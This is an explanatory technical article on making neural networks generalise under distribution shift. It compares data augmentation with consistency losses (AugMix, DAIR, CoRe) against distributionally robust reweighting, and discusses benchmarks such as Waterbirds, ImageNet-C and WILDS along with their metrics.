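# Data augmentation with consistency losses and distributionally robust reweighting: two ways to make neural networks generalise out of distribution

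## Distribution shifts and how robustness to them is measured

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and that of the data it encounters in use. Neural networks often lose much of their accuracy under such a shift. Maintaining accuracy despite the shift is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, and two families of training methods aim to achieve it. Data augmentation with a consistency loss alters the training inputs and penalises the network when its predictions change. Distributionally robust reweighting gives more weight to the training examples on which the network does worst. The two families rely on different assumptions about what will change, and researchers usually evaluate them on different test sets with different scores.

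### A classifier that relies on the background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset for the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Its images were made by cutting birds out of their original photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The background therefore predicts the label well in training, but it does not predict it at all in the test set, where each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but not after the shift is called a spurious feature.

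Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network with 50 layers, until it classified every training image correctly. Its accuracy was 97.3% on new images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set, but 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background, where random guessing would score 50%.

They had used the ordinary training procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The risk of a classifier $f$ is its expected loss, $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)]$, where $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, and the loss $\ell$ a number that is large when the prediction is bad. Nobody can compute an expectation over all future photographs, so ERM minimises the average over the $n$ training examples instead:

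$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

The 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight in that average. A classifier that got all of them wrong and everything else right would still score 98.8% in training, and one that used only the background would score 95%. The ResNet-50 did fit the 56 images, but what it learned from them did not generalise well enough to new images in which the background did not match the bird.

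How bad a shift can get depends a good deal on support, the set of inputs that a distribution can produce with non-zero probability. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, define support over pairs of input and label, as $\{(x,y): p(x,y)>0\}$, and sort shifts into four cases: the training and test supports coincide, the training support is wider, the test support is wider, or the two partly overlap. In Waterbirds the supports coincide, at least in terms of birds and backgrounds, because all four combinations occur in training and only their proportions change. If the test set also contained birds on snow, its support would be wider. The four cases are hard to distinguish using samples alone because, as Fang and colleagues point out, existing statistical tests for a shift come out positive whether or not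 the support has also changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, divide distribution shifts more finely and test 19 methods on the resulting types. They describe each input by a list of attributes, such as shape, colour or the hospital that took the scan, and one of these attributes is the label. They assume that a shift changes how often attribute values occur, individually and in combination, while the process that turns a set of attributes into an image stays the same. In their test distribution, every combination is equally common. The running example is a set of coloured shapes, where the task is to name the shape.

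In a spurious correlation, two attributes are correlated in the training data but independent in the test data. For example, most ellipses in the training set might be blue and most hearts red. For correlated values $a$ and $b$, such as blue and ellipse, $p_{\text{train}}(a\mid b)>p_{\text{train}}(a)$. If colour is easier to detect than shape, the network may use colour to predict shape. Waterbirds has the same kind of correlation, with background in place of colour.

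In low-data drift, some value $v$ of an attribute is much rarer in the training data than in the test data, $p_{\text{train}}(a=v)\ll p_{\text{test}}(a=v)$. The attribute need not be linked to the label. For example, a training set might have only a few red shapes of every kind, while the test set has many.

Unseen data shift is the limiting case of low-data drift, in which an attribute value occurs at test time but never in training ($p_{\text{train}}(a=v)=0$ and $p_{\text{test}}(a=v)>0$). Wiles and colleagues also require that training include more than one other value of the attribute. A network that has seen blue and green hearts has some reason to treat colour as irrelevant when it is shown a red one. Under unseen data shift, the test support extends beyond the training support. A perfect spurious correlation can have the same effect. If the training set had no waterbirds on land, for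 example, that combination would lie outside the training support.

Corruption of the input, such as noise or blur, is a case of unseen values. Noise is an attribute whose only value in a clean training set is "none", while the test set contains other values. The training set therefore fails the condition about variety, and the network cannot learn from it that noise is irrelevant, so whoever trains the network has to supply the variation.

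Real datasets combine these shifts. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use a similar list of four, which separates a shortage of some attribute values from a shortage of some labels. They classify Waterbirds as having both shortages and a spurious correlation. Its largest group, landbirds on land, has 3,498 images, or 73% of the training set.

### What each family needs

Augmentation relies on a guess about which changes to an input don't change the correct label. A gull rotated by ten degrees is still a gull, so the network can train on rotated copies with the same label. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu et al., 2019) adds a consistency loss, a penalty that grows as the network's outputs for a photograph and its altered copies diverge. The hope is that a network made insensitive to many artificial changes will also be insensitive to changes nobody anticipated, such as fog. This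 method requires no examples from the test distribution and no extra labels, but the guess must be right for the task. Altering colours does little harm when the task is to tell cars from chairs, but it makes the label invalid when the task is to recognise blond hair.

Reweighting needs examples of the rare cases, and usually labels that mark them. To make the four combinations in Waterbirds count equally, each of the 56 waterbirds on land has to count about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. Setting these weights requires a record of the background of every training image, although the network does not need to know the background at test time. Reweighting cannot help with a case that has no training examples. Fang and colleagues prove that a correctly weighted training loss equals the test loss in expectation, for every classifier, so long as the training support covers the test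 support. Otherwise it is strictly lower, because part of the test loss arises where there are no training examples to weight. The classifier may still do well there if the pattern it learned happens to continue outside the training support. In a toy problem of theirs, with training points in two squares of a four-square grid and test points in all four, weighting worked in one version of the task and failed completely in another.

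### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The usual test for augmentation is ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It starts from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applies 15 corruptions to them:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
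- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the error of modern networks rose from 22% on the ordinary images to 64% on the corrupted ones.

The score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For a network $f$ and a corruption $c$, let $E^{f}_{s,c}$ be the share of images that $f$ gets wrong at severity $s$. Fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so the benchmark divides by the errors of AlexNet, an older network, to put the corruptions on one scale:

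$$\text{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mCE is the average of the 15 values, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A ResNet-50 trained by ERM scores 76.7, which means that on a typical corruption it makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets 76.7% of the corrupted images wrong.

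A network can also lower its mCE merely by becoming more accurate on all images, including clean ones. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images and AlexNet 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing, so that it measures only the error that the corruption adds. On that measure, robustness seemed to have declined slightly from AlexNet to ResNet. Papers on augmentation mostly quote the plain mCE, which has to be read alongside the clean error. For CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply the same corruptions to two collections of much smaller images, the convention is to report the average error without dividing by AlexNet's.

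A low mCE is evidence of OOD generalisation only if the network has not trained on the test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage such training and ask researchers to declare it. They allow ordinary cropping and mirroring, and distortions that are not in the test, such as uniform noise. For AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the image operations that overlapped with the test, including changes of contrast and brightness.

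The rule has become impossible to keep for the largest current models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a collection of images and captions taken from the web, and easily found noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures. A good score from a model trained on such data may only reflect its earlier exposure to these corruptions. Scores on ImageNet-C are also clustering near the maximum. Their replacement has six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. They argue partly that models score lower on it, but this is weak evidence on its own because they tuned the highest severity until either people or one particular model fell to chance. Better evidence comes from measuring the distance between image collections in a network's feature space, where LAION-C is about 70 from LAION and ImageNet-C is about 40. ImageNet-C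 is still a suitable test for networks trained only on ImageNet, as most of those in the augmentation literature are.

### Group datasets and worst-group accuracy

Reweighting has a different set of tests. Sagawa and colleagues used three datasets, each divided in advance into groups. Each group has one label and one value of a spurious feature, so two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. The table shows the accuracies they reported for networks trained by ERM until they fitted the training data.

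| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another | negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

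CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences. The crowdworkers who wrote MultiNLI's sentences tended to use words like "never" and "nothing" when asked for a contradiction, so negation words are spuriously correlated with the contradiction label.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, $\min_{g}P(f(x)=y\mid g)$. It is often estimated from few examples, since groups that are rare in training data are rare in test data too. To get a usable estimate, Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set and moved a larger share of MultiNLI into its test set. Because the Waterbirds test set is balanced, they compute its average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data. An unweighted average would be lower. They also balanced the Waterbirds validation set, which they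 used to choose hyperparameters, and they warn that this choice would be noisier with a skewed validation set.

Worst-group accuracy is an incomplete measure of performance. Yang and colleagues found a trade-off between it and worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a network's positive predictions that are correct. For example, a network that labels more men as blond will identify more of the blond men but may also mislabel more of the others.

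The datasets are also not interchangeable. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied settings. One likely reason is that some groups in NICO++ have no training examples. Bell and colleagues also estimated how much of each benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation, by measuring how much better a reweighted network predicts the worst group's labels than an ERM network does. On their logarithmic scale, CelebA scores 2.39, Waterbirds 1.32 and MultiNLI −0.15, so reweighting made the prediction slightly worse on MultiNLI. This measure is somewhat circular because it judges tests of reweighting by whether reweighting helps, and repeating the calculation with group DRO, a related method, does not remove the circularity.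 But Yang and colleagues, who used the frequencies of labels and attributes, also do not list MultiNLI as having a spurious correlation. Gains on MultiNLI are therefore weaker evidence than gains on CelebA or Waterbirds that a method has stopped a network from relying on spurious features.

### Why a good score on one test need not carry over

Corruptions in ImageNet-C, such as fog, can obscure an image's background but do not replace it, so a network that identifies waterbirds by the water can still do quite well. Test images in Waterbirds are clean, and their combinations of bird and background have occurred in training, so a network that fails under mild noise can still have excellent worst-group accuracy. The mCE averages over all images, so a combination that makes up 1% of them hardly affects it, whereas worst-group accuracy depends only on the lowest group.

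The design of the tests gives reason not to expect one kind of robustness to bring another, and the most relevant measurements support this. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which models were robust to image corruptions but not to a change of dataset, and one in which a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images. Neither comparison tests mCE directly against worst-group accuracy.

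WILDS, the benchmark by Koh and colleagues, collects ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts rather than synthetic ones. Some test on sources absent from training (domain generalisation), such as tissue slides from a new hospital for tumour detection or photos from new camera traps for species recognition. Others keep the same sources but change their proportions (subpopulation shift), and several do both. The metric depends on the application. For Amazon product reviews, it is the accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile. For satellite images, it is the accuracy in the worst region, after training on images from before 2013 and testing on images from 2016 onwards. In their example, a model reached 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Koh and colleagues included only shifts that cause a clear drop in performance and left out several that did not, including object recognition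 for self-driving cars across locations, so WILDS does not show how often real shifts do harm.

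## How augmentation with a consistency loss works

AugMix is a good method to start with because Hendrycks and colleagues measured separately what the altered images and the consistency loss contribute.

### How AugMix alters an image

AugMix uses simple image operations such as rotating, shifting or posterising a picture (posterising reduces the number of colour levels). It makes an altered copy of an image $x$ in four steps, with fresh random choices every time:

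1. Pick three operations at random. Apply only the first, the first two, or all three in sequence, with equal probability. The severity is also random, so a rotation might be by 2 degrees or by −15. This sequence is a chain, $c_1$.
2. Make two more chains, $c_2$ and $c_3$, each starting again from the original image.
3. Draw three weights that are non-negative and sum to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution. At the default setting, all such triples are equally likely. Average the three images pixel by pixel with these weights: $x_{\text{aug}}=w_1c_1(x)+w_2c_2(x)+w_3c_3(x)$.
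4. Draw a number $m$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, which is uniform by default, and blend the result with the original: $x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}$.

For example, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $m=0.4$, the final image is 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain.

The randomness addresses the tendency of networks to memorise the particular distortions they train on. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this happened, so that training with one kind of blur did not help with another. Averaging several short chains of operations and then blending in the original adds variety with less damage to the image than a longer chain, because a picture soon stops looking real after many operations in a row.

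None of the operations overlaps with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so the network met those only at test time.

### The Jensen-Shannon loss

For each training image, AugMix makes two altered copies, and the network makes three predictions: $p_0$ for the original, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the copies. Each prediction is a list of probabilities, one per class. The training loss for an image with correct label $y$ is

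$$-\log p_0(y)+\lambda\,\text{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The second is the consistency loss, weighted by $\lambda$. Only the original image has a label in this formula, so the copies affect training solely through the requirement that their predictions agree with the others.

To compute the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, take the mean of the three predictions, $M=(p_0+p_1+p_2)/3$, and average their Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences from it:

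$$\text{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\text{KL}[p_i\,\|\,M],\qquad \text{KL}[p\,\|\,M]=\sum_k p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{M(k)}.$$

Suppose a two-class model predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the original and (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) for the copies. The mean prediction is (0.7, 0.3). The KL divergence of the first prediction from the mean is $0.9\log(0.9/0.7)+0.1\log(0.1/0.3)\approx 0.116$. The second prediction equals the mean, so its divergence is 0, and the third's is about 0.087. The average of the three is about 0.068 nats, the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural.

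If the first class is correct, the cross-entropy is $-\log 0.9\approx 0.105$. If $\lambda=10$, the penalty would be 0.68, which is most of the loss. Training can reduce the penalty by bringing the three predictions closer together. A network that predicted (0.5, 0.5) for every image would have no penalty, but its cross-entropy would be high, so the loss needs both terms.

The JS divergence cannot exceed $\log 3\approx 1.10$. Because $M$ contains a third of every prediction, $p_i(k)$ is never more than three times $M(k)$, so no KL term exceeds $\log 3$. Hendrycks and colleagues give a different bound, the logarithm of the number of classes, which is tighter only when there are two classes. The KL divergence of one prediction directly from another can be arbitrarily large, for example when the original's prediction gives a class a probability of 0.5 and a copy's prediction gives it almost 0.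 One badly distorted copy could then dominate a training step.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the loss with the original and one copy, which worked less well than using two copies. Using three copies was only marginally better than using two.

### What the images and the loss each contribute

To separate the effects of the two parts, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with different components of the method switched on. The table gives its average error on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes.

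| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random operations | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random operations and JS loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains, no JS loss | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains and JS loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from the augmented images. On CIFAR-10-C, the mixed chains alone lower the error by 13.8 points, and the JS loss then removes another 1.9. On CIFAR-100-C, the loss accounts for 3.9 points of a total reduction of 17.4. The table doesn't report variation over repeated runs, but the loss helped in all four comparisons. Greater accuracy on clean images explains almost none of the improvement, since the same network's clean error on CIFAR-10 fell only from 5.2% to 4.9%.

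On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4, and the clean error fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported an mCE of 76.7 for a ResNet-50 that also had a clean error of 23.9%, and against that baseline the gain is 8.3 points instead of 12.2. The AugMix model also trained for 180 epochs, or passes through the data. Among the competing methods, Hendrycks and colleagues mention this longer schedule only for AutoAugment, which searches for a good set of operations and reached an mCE of 72.7.

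Random operations without mixing or the JS loss reached an mCE of 76.1, so they account for 4.5 points of the 12.2-point reduction in mCE on ImageNet. Mixing and the loss together account for the rest, but the main ImageNet comparison has no run that separates their effects. The gain also varied by corruption, with the corruption error falling from 79 to 58 for contrast and from 84 to 66 for motion blur, but only from 65 to 58 for brightness.

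A related test, ImageNet-P, is closer to what the consistency loss trains for. It uses short videos in which a perturbation changes slightly from frame to frame, and the score is how often the prediction changes between neighbouring frames, relative to AlexNet. AugMix lowered this score from 57.2% to 37.4%. It also reduced the typical gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, from 23.0% to 8.5% averaged over four architectures.

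The JS loss requires the network to process three images for every one in standard training. Kim, Choo and Song (2020), in *Puzzle Mix*, argue that there is a better use for the extra computation. Their method builds on mixup, which blends two different training images and blends their labels in the same proportion. Puzzle Mix uses the gradient of the loss to find the regions of each image that matter most to the network. It then chooses which image to show in each region, and moves important regions to where they will remain visible. When applied to AugMix images, Puzzle Mix needs one additional network evaluation per batch, whereas the JS loss needs two.

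In their test on CIFAR-100-C, with a larger Wide ResNet and 19 corruptions, this combination had an error of 29.91%, compared with 32.22% for AugMix with the JS loss. Kim and colleagues replaced the JS loss with another method instead of just removing it, so the result does not show that the JS loss is useless. Their method also lowered the error on clean images, from 20.45% to 16.50%. The corruptions added 13.4 points of error for the Puzzle Mix version and 11.8 for AugMix with the JS loss, so the lower total comes from better accuracy on images in general. Puzzle Mix without AugMix images had an error of 42.46% on the corrupted test, so the altered images again mattered more.

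### What the penalty holds constant

A consistency loss can compare two images at several points in the computation. The JS and KL divergences compare output probabilities. Other losses compare logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities in its last step. For example, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, penalise the variance of the logits across images of the same object.

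The choice between comparing logits and comparing probabilities matters most when the network is confident. If a two-class network gives logits of (5, 0) for an image and (10, 0) for its augmented copy, the probabilities of the first class are 0.993 and 0.99995. The JS divergence between the two predictions is only about 0.002 nats, while the squared distance between the logits is 25. A penalty on logits therefore still has an effect when the predicted probabilities are almost identical.

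Both kinds of penalty assume that the correct output is the same for the image and its copy. Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021) give a counterexample in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*. The network is asked how many zebras are in a photograph of two zebras. When an edit removes one of them, the correct answer changes from 2 to 1. Penalising differences between the outputs would push the network towards giving the same answer for both pictures, but it is still reasonable to want the network to do equally well on both.

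Their method, DAIR (data augmented loss invariant regularisation), therefore compares the losses. Let $\ell$ be the loss on the original with its label and $\tilde\ell$ the loss on the copy with its own, possibly different, label. DAIR minimises

$$\tfrac12\ell+\tfrac12\tilde\ell+\lambda\left(\sqrt{\ell}-\sqrt{\tilde\ell}\right)^2.$$

With cross-entropy, equal losses mean that the network gives the correct answer the same probability in both cases, whatever that answer is.

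The square roots make the penalty milder while the network is still bad at the task. For example, losses of 9 and 4 give a penalty of $(3-2)^2=1$, while losses of 5 and 0, which also differ by 5, give a penalty of 5. Early in training, when all losses are high, the network can therefore learn to classify the originals first, and the pressure for consistency increases as their loss approaches zero. In a trial with handwritten digits, a version that penalised the plain difference between losses deteriorated into random guessing when $\lambda$ was large.

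Huang and colleagues tested DAIR on two tasks in which the label changes. In the first, a language model keeps track of what a user wants in a conversation, for example a taxi to a particular place. The training copies had scrambled place names, so "cambridge" might become "bmcedrgia", and the label changed to match. One test set kept the original British place names and another replaced them with American ones. In the second task, a model answers questions about photographs, and the copies were edited to remove an object relevant to the answer. Consistency on this task is the share of questions answered correctly before the edit that the model also answered correctly after it.

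| Training | Dialogue accuracy, original names | Dialogue accuracy, new names | Picture questions, accuracy | Picture questions, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 54.83% | 48.44% | 45.89% | 57.9% |
| Augmentation | 59.15% | 53.11% | 48.32% | 56.3% |
| Augmentation and KL penalty | 51.24% | 40.53% | 48.20% | 34.8% |
| Augmentation and DAIR | 59.98% | 56.09% | 49.75% | 71.6% |

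In the dialogue task, training with the KL penalty worked worse than training without augmentation. The penalty pushes the model to ignore the place name, which is part of what the model has to report. On the picture questions, the penalty hardly affected accuracy but greatly reduced consistency.

DAIR's flexibility has two drawbacks. DAIR needs a correct label for every copy, whereas a penalty on outputs can use unlabelled images. It is also a weaker constraint than a penalty on outputs when the label stays the same. For example, the predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) have the same loss if the first class is correct, even though they assign the remaining probability to different classes.

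### Why a penalty can beat training on the same copies

The obvious alternative to a consistency loss is to add the altered copies to the training set with their labels and minimise the average loss. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) compares the two approaches mathematically, starting with linear regression.

Let there be $d$ input features, $N$ training examples and random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the labels. Suppose that the alterations change the inputs in $d_{\text{aug}}$ directions that have no bearing on the correct answer. A strict consistency requirement forces the model to give each copy the same prediction as its original, which is possible only if the model ignores those directions. It then has $d-d_{\text{aug}}$ quantities left to estimate, each of which adds $\sigma^2/N$ to the expected error. On the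 original and altered inputs taken together, the expected errors in excess of the best possible are

$$\text{with consistency: }\frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N},\qquad \text{with labelled copies: }\frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}}+d')\,\sigma^2}{N},$$

where $d'$ lies between 0 and $d_{\text{aug}}$, depending on the alteration.

The extra $d'$ arises because each copy keeps its original's label, including the noise in it. In a small training set, an irrelevant feature can happen to correlate with that noise. If every copy reverses the feature's sign, the correlation in the copies cancels the correlation in the originals, and least squares gives the feature no weight. If every copy doubles the feature instead, the correlations don't cancel, and the model uses the feature to fit noise. The consistency requirement eliminates the feature in both cases, because a model whose prediction stays the same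 when the feature changes sign or doubles must give it zero weight.

For 30 features, 50 examples, a noise variance of 1 and alterations in 25 directions, the excess error is $5/50=0.1$ with the consistency requirement and between 0.1 and $30/50=0.6$ with labelled copies. Simulations by Yang, Dong and colleagues matched the formulas.

Real alterations sometimes change the correct answer slightly, which makes a strict consistency requirement too strong. Yang, Dong and colleagues show that a finite $\lambda$ can deal with this in the linear case. Training on altered copies with the original labels teaches the model slightly wrong answers, which leaves an error that more data cannot remove. The consistency loss method uses labels only for the originals, so its excess error can shrink to zero as the training set grows, provided $\lambda$ shrinks too.

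They also ran a controlled comparison with a neural network, using 10,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images and seven altered copies of each. Labelled copies gave an accuracy of 69.40%. The consistency loss gave 70.56% at $\lambda=5$, but only 68.63% at $\lambda=1$ and 68.65% at $\lambda=20$, so its advantage depends on tuning $\lambda$. In a separate set of runs with one copy per image, the consistency loss gave 70.06% and labelled copies gave 67.92%. This fits the theory, in which the consistency loss makes better use of a small number of copies. With ten transformations in a row, labelled copies did better, 69.66% to 68.95%, probably because many of the images no longer matched their labels. All these tests used ordinary CIFAR-100 images, so they show that the consistency loss helps a network learn more from limited data, but they don't show that it protects against a distribution shift.

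One argument about spurious features holds even with unlimited data. Huang and colleagues consider a target $y=x+\varepsilon$, where $x$ is a genuine input and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The model also receives a spurious feature $s$, which equals $y$ in training and 0 at test time. In the altered copies, $s=y/2+n$ for some random $n$, which weakens the link between $s$ and $y$ without breaking it. The model predicts $w_1x+w_2s$. With variances of 1 for $x$, 0.25 for $\varepsilon$ and 0.1 for $n$, their formulas give the following results.

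| Training | $w_1$ (genuine) | $w_2$ (spurious) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Labelled copies | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Copies and DAIR, very large $\lambda$ | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The lowest possible error is 0.25, since nothing predicts $\varepsilon$ at test time. The model with labelled copies stops at 0.52 because it minimises the average error over originals and copies, and using $s$ reduces the error on the originals enough to outweigh some added error on the copies. The penalty prevents this tradeoff because $n$ is random, so the errors on an original and its copy can match across all examples only if $w_2=0$. Labelled copies alone would also lead to the right answer if $n$ were very large, but the penalty works even when the alteration is weak.

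The same thing happened with a neural network trained to tell low digits from high ones in images of coloured digits. The colour matched the label in 90% of the training images, and this relation was reversed in the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, which limited the attainable accuracy to 75%. Adding recoloured copies with their labels never gave more than 50%, the level of random guessing. Using the same copies with a KL or DAIR penalty gave about 72%.

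ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, is a more realistic test. Huang and colleagues used copies of the training photographs in which each object appeared on a random background, then tested the networks on several kinds of altered image.

| Training | Original images | Object on a background from another class | Object alone | Background with object blacked out (lower is better) |
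|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 69.43% | 34.27% | 44.00% | 25.83% |
| Labelled copies | 64.02% | 48.17% | 56.62% | 16.91% |
| Copies and KL penalty | 70.84% | 64.07% | 67.48% | 13.23% |
| Copies and DAIR | 72.91% | 62.02% | 66.15% | 17.19% |

When the background came from another class, the KL penalty added 16 points to the result from labelled copies alone, while the JS loss in AugMix added between two and four. The regression example suggests that this is because the background of an original photograph helps to predict its label, so a network benefits from continuing to use it unless a penalty discourages this. The rotations in AugMix don't remove a shortcut of this kind. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and no one has varied this factor alone in them. In the background experiment, the label stays the same, and the KL penalty does slightly better than DAIR on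 the altered images.

A penalty adds little when the augmented copies already cover the shift. Huang and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on digits rotated to any angle. The KL and DAIR penalties improved on training with labelled copies alone when the copies were rotated by up to 30 degrees, but no penalty did when the copies covered every angle.

### Where the pairs come from

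The consistency loss can only remove a network's sensitivity to things that differ between the two members of a pair, so the source of the pairs determines what the method protects against.

Hand-written operations like those in AugMix take little compute and need no extra data. Style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the texture of another picture, makes larger changes. Hendrycks and colleagues report an mCE of 73.3 for a network trained on ImageNet together with repainted copies. Combining these copies with AugMix gave 64.9, the lowest value in their comparison. However, clean error was 25.2%, compared with 22.4% for AugMix alone, and predictions on the ImageNet-P videos were slightly less stable.

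One can also use the network itself to compute the copies. An adversarial example is an image with a tiny change calculated to make the network fail. Training on such images makes the network more resistant to these attacks but helps little with other shifts. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the average error on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C only from 29.0% to 27.2%, while the error on clean images rose from 5.4% to 17.3%. AugMix reduced the error on the corrupted images to 12.5% without any loss of clean accuracy.

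In a further test with questions about photographs, Huang and colleagues edited out an object irrelevant to the question, so the answer should stay the same. Predictions changed after the edit in 8.64% of cases without augmentation, 7.47% with labelled copies, 7.07% with a KL penalty and 6.33% with DAIR. A much larger $\lambda$ raised the consistency score to 98% but reduced accuracy by six or seven points.

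Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use natural pairs, which are unaltered photographs known to show the same person or object. They divide what determines an image into core features, whose distribution within a class stays the same after the shift, and style features such as brightness, posture or image quality, whose distribution may change. They assume that two photographs with the same label that show the same person differ only in style.

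In one example, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained a network to detect whether a person is wearing glasses. In the training set, photographs of people with glasses were lower quality than the others. The network misclassified 2% of new images with the same pattern, but 65% when they reversed the relation between glasses and quality. Someone who had foreseen the problem could have added blurred copies of the sharp photographs. With natural pairs, nobody has to know in advance that image quality is the problem.

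Their method, conditional variance regularisation (CoRe), sorts the training images into $m$ sets $S_1,\dots,S_m$, so that the images in a set have the same label and the same identity. For each set $S_j$ it computes the variance $v_j$ of the logits, which is their mean squared distance from their average. The penalty is the mean of these variances, and the method adds $\lambda$ times this penalty to the usual loss:

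$$\hat C=\frac{v_1+v_2+\dots+v_m}{m}.$$ If two photographs of the same man with glasses have logits of 2.0 and 0.4, their mean is 1.2 and their variance 0.64. A person with only one photograph contributes nothing to the penalty.

The consistency loss can work even when few points are paired. In a simulated task where only about 500 of 20,000 points were paired, ordinary training had a test error of about 51% after the style changed. With the consistency loss at $\lambda=1$, the error was close to zero.

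Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove that the consistency penalty works in a simple case, a linear classifier with style features that affect the image linearly. If the classifier gives any weight to a style feature, a large enough change in that feature can make the loss arbitrarily high. Ordinary training leaves some such weight, so its worst-case loss is infinite. Two images of the same person differ only in the style directions. Given enough pairs (at least as many as there are style features), these differences span all the style directions, and an infinitely strong penalty removes the classifier's sensitivity to them. As the training set grows, the worst-case loss then approaches the lowest value that any classifier of this kind can attain.

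For small shifts, a second theorem covers more general models and tells the user how large $\lambda$ should be. It applies to a version of the penalty that uses the standard deviation of the loss within each set instead of the variance of the logits. Let $\mathcal F_\xi$ contain all distributions whose style differs from the training distribution by at most $\xi$, measured relative to how much style naturally varies between images of the same object. To a first approximation,

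$$\sup_{F\in\mathcal F_\xi}\mathbb E_F[\ell]\;\approx\;\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[\ell]+\sqrt{\xi}\;\mathbb E\big[\text{standard deviation of }\ell\text{ within a set}\big].$$

The left side is the highest expected loss over a set of possible distributions, which is the kind of quantity distributionally robust methods minimise. The right side is an average loss plus a consistency penalty with $\lambda=\sqrt\xi$. In this setting, penalising inconsistency is therefore nearly equivalent to minimising the worst-case loss. The approximation assumes unlimited data and is reliable only when the shift and the natural variation in style are both small. Since the size of a future shift is unknown, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest using the largest $\lambda$ that does not greatly increase the loss on validation data.

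Augmented images fit the same scheme if the identity is the index of the original photograph. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen report that training with the penalty then reaches the same test error with fewer augmented copies than ordinary training on the pooled images, which agrees with the theory of Yang, Dong and colleagues.

Training on natural pairs still requires an assumption about what will change. Instead of guessing which operations to apply, the researcher guesses that the available photographs vary in the right ways. If every photograph of a given person came from the same camera, image quality would not vary within that person's set, and the penalty would not stop the network from using image quality to detect glasses.

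## Where augmentation and consistency losses fail

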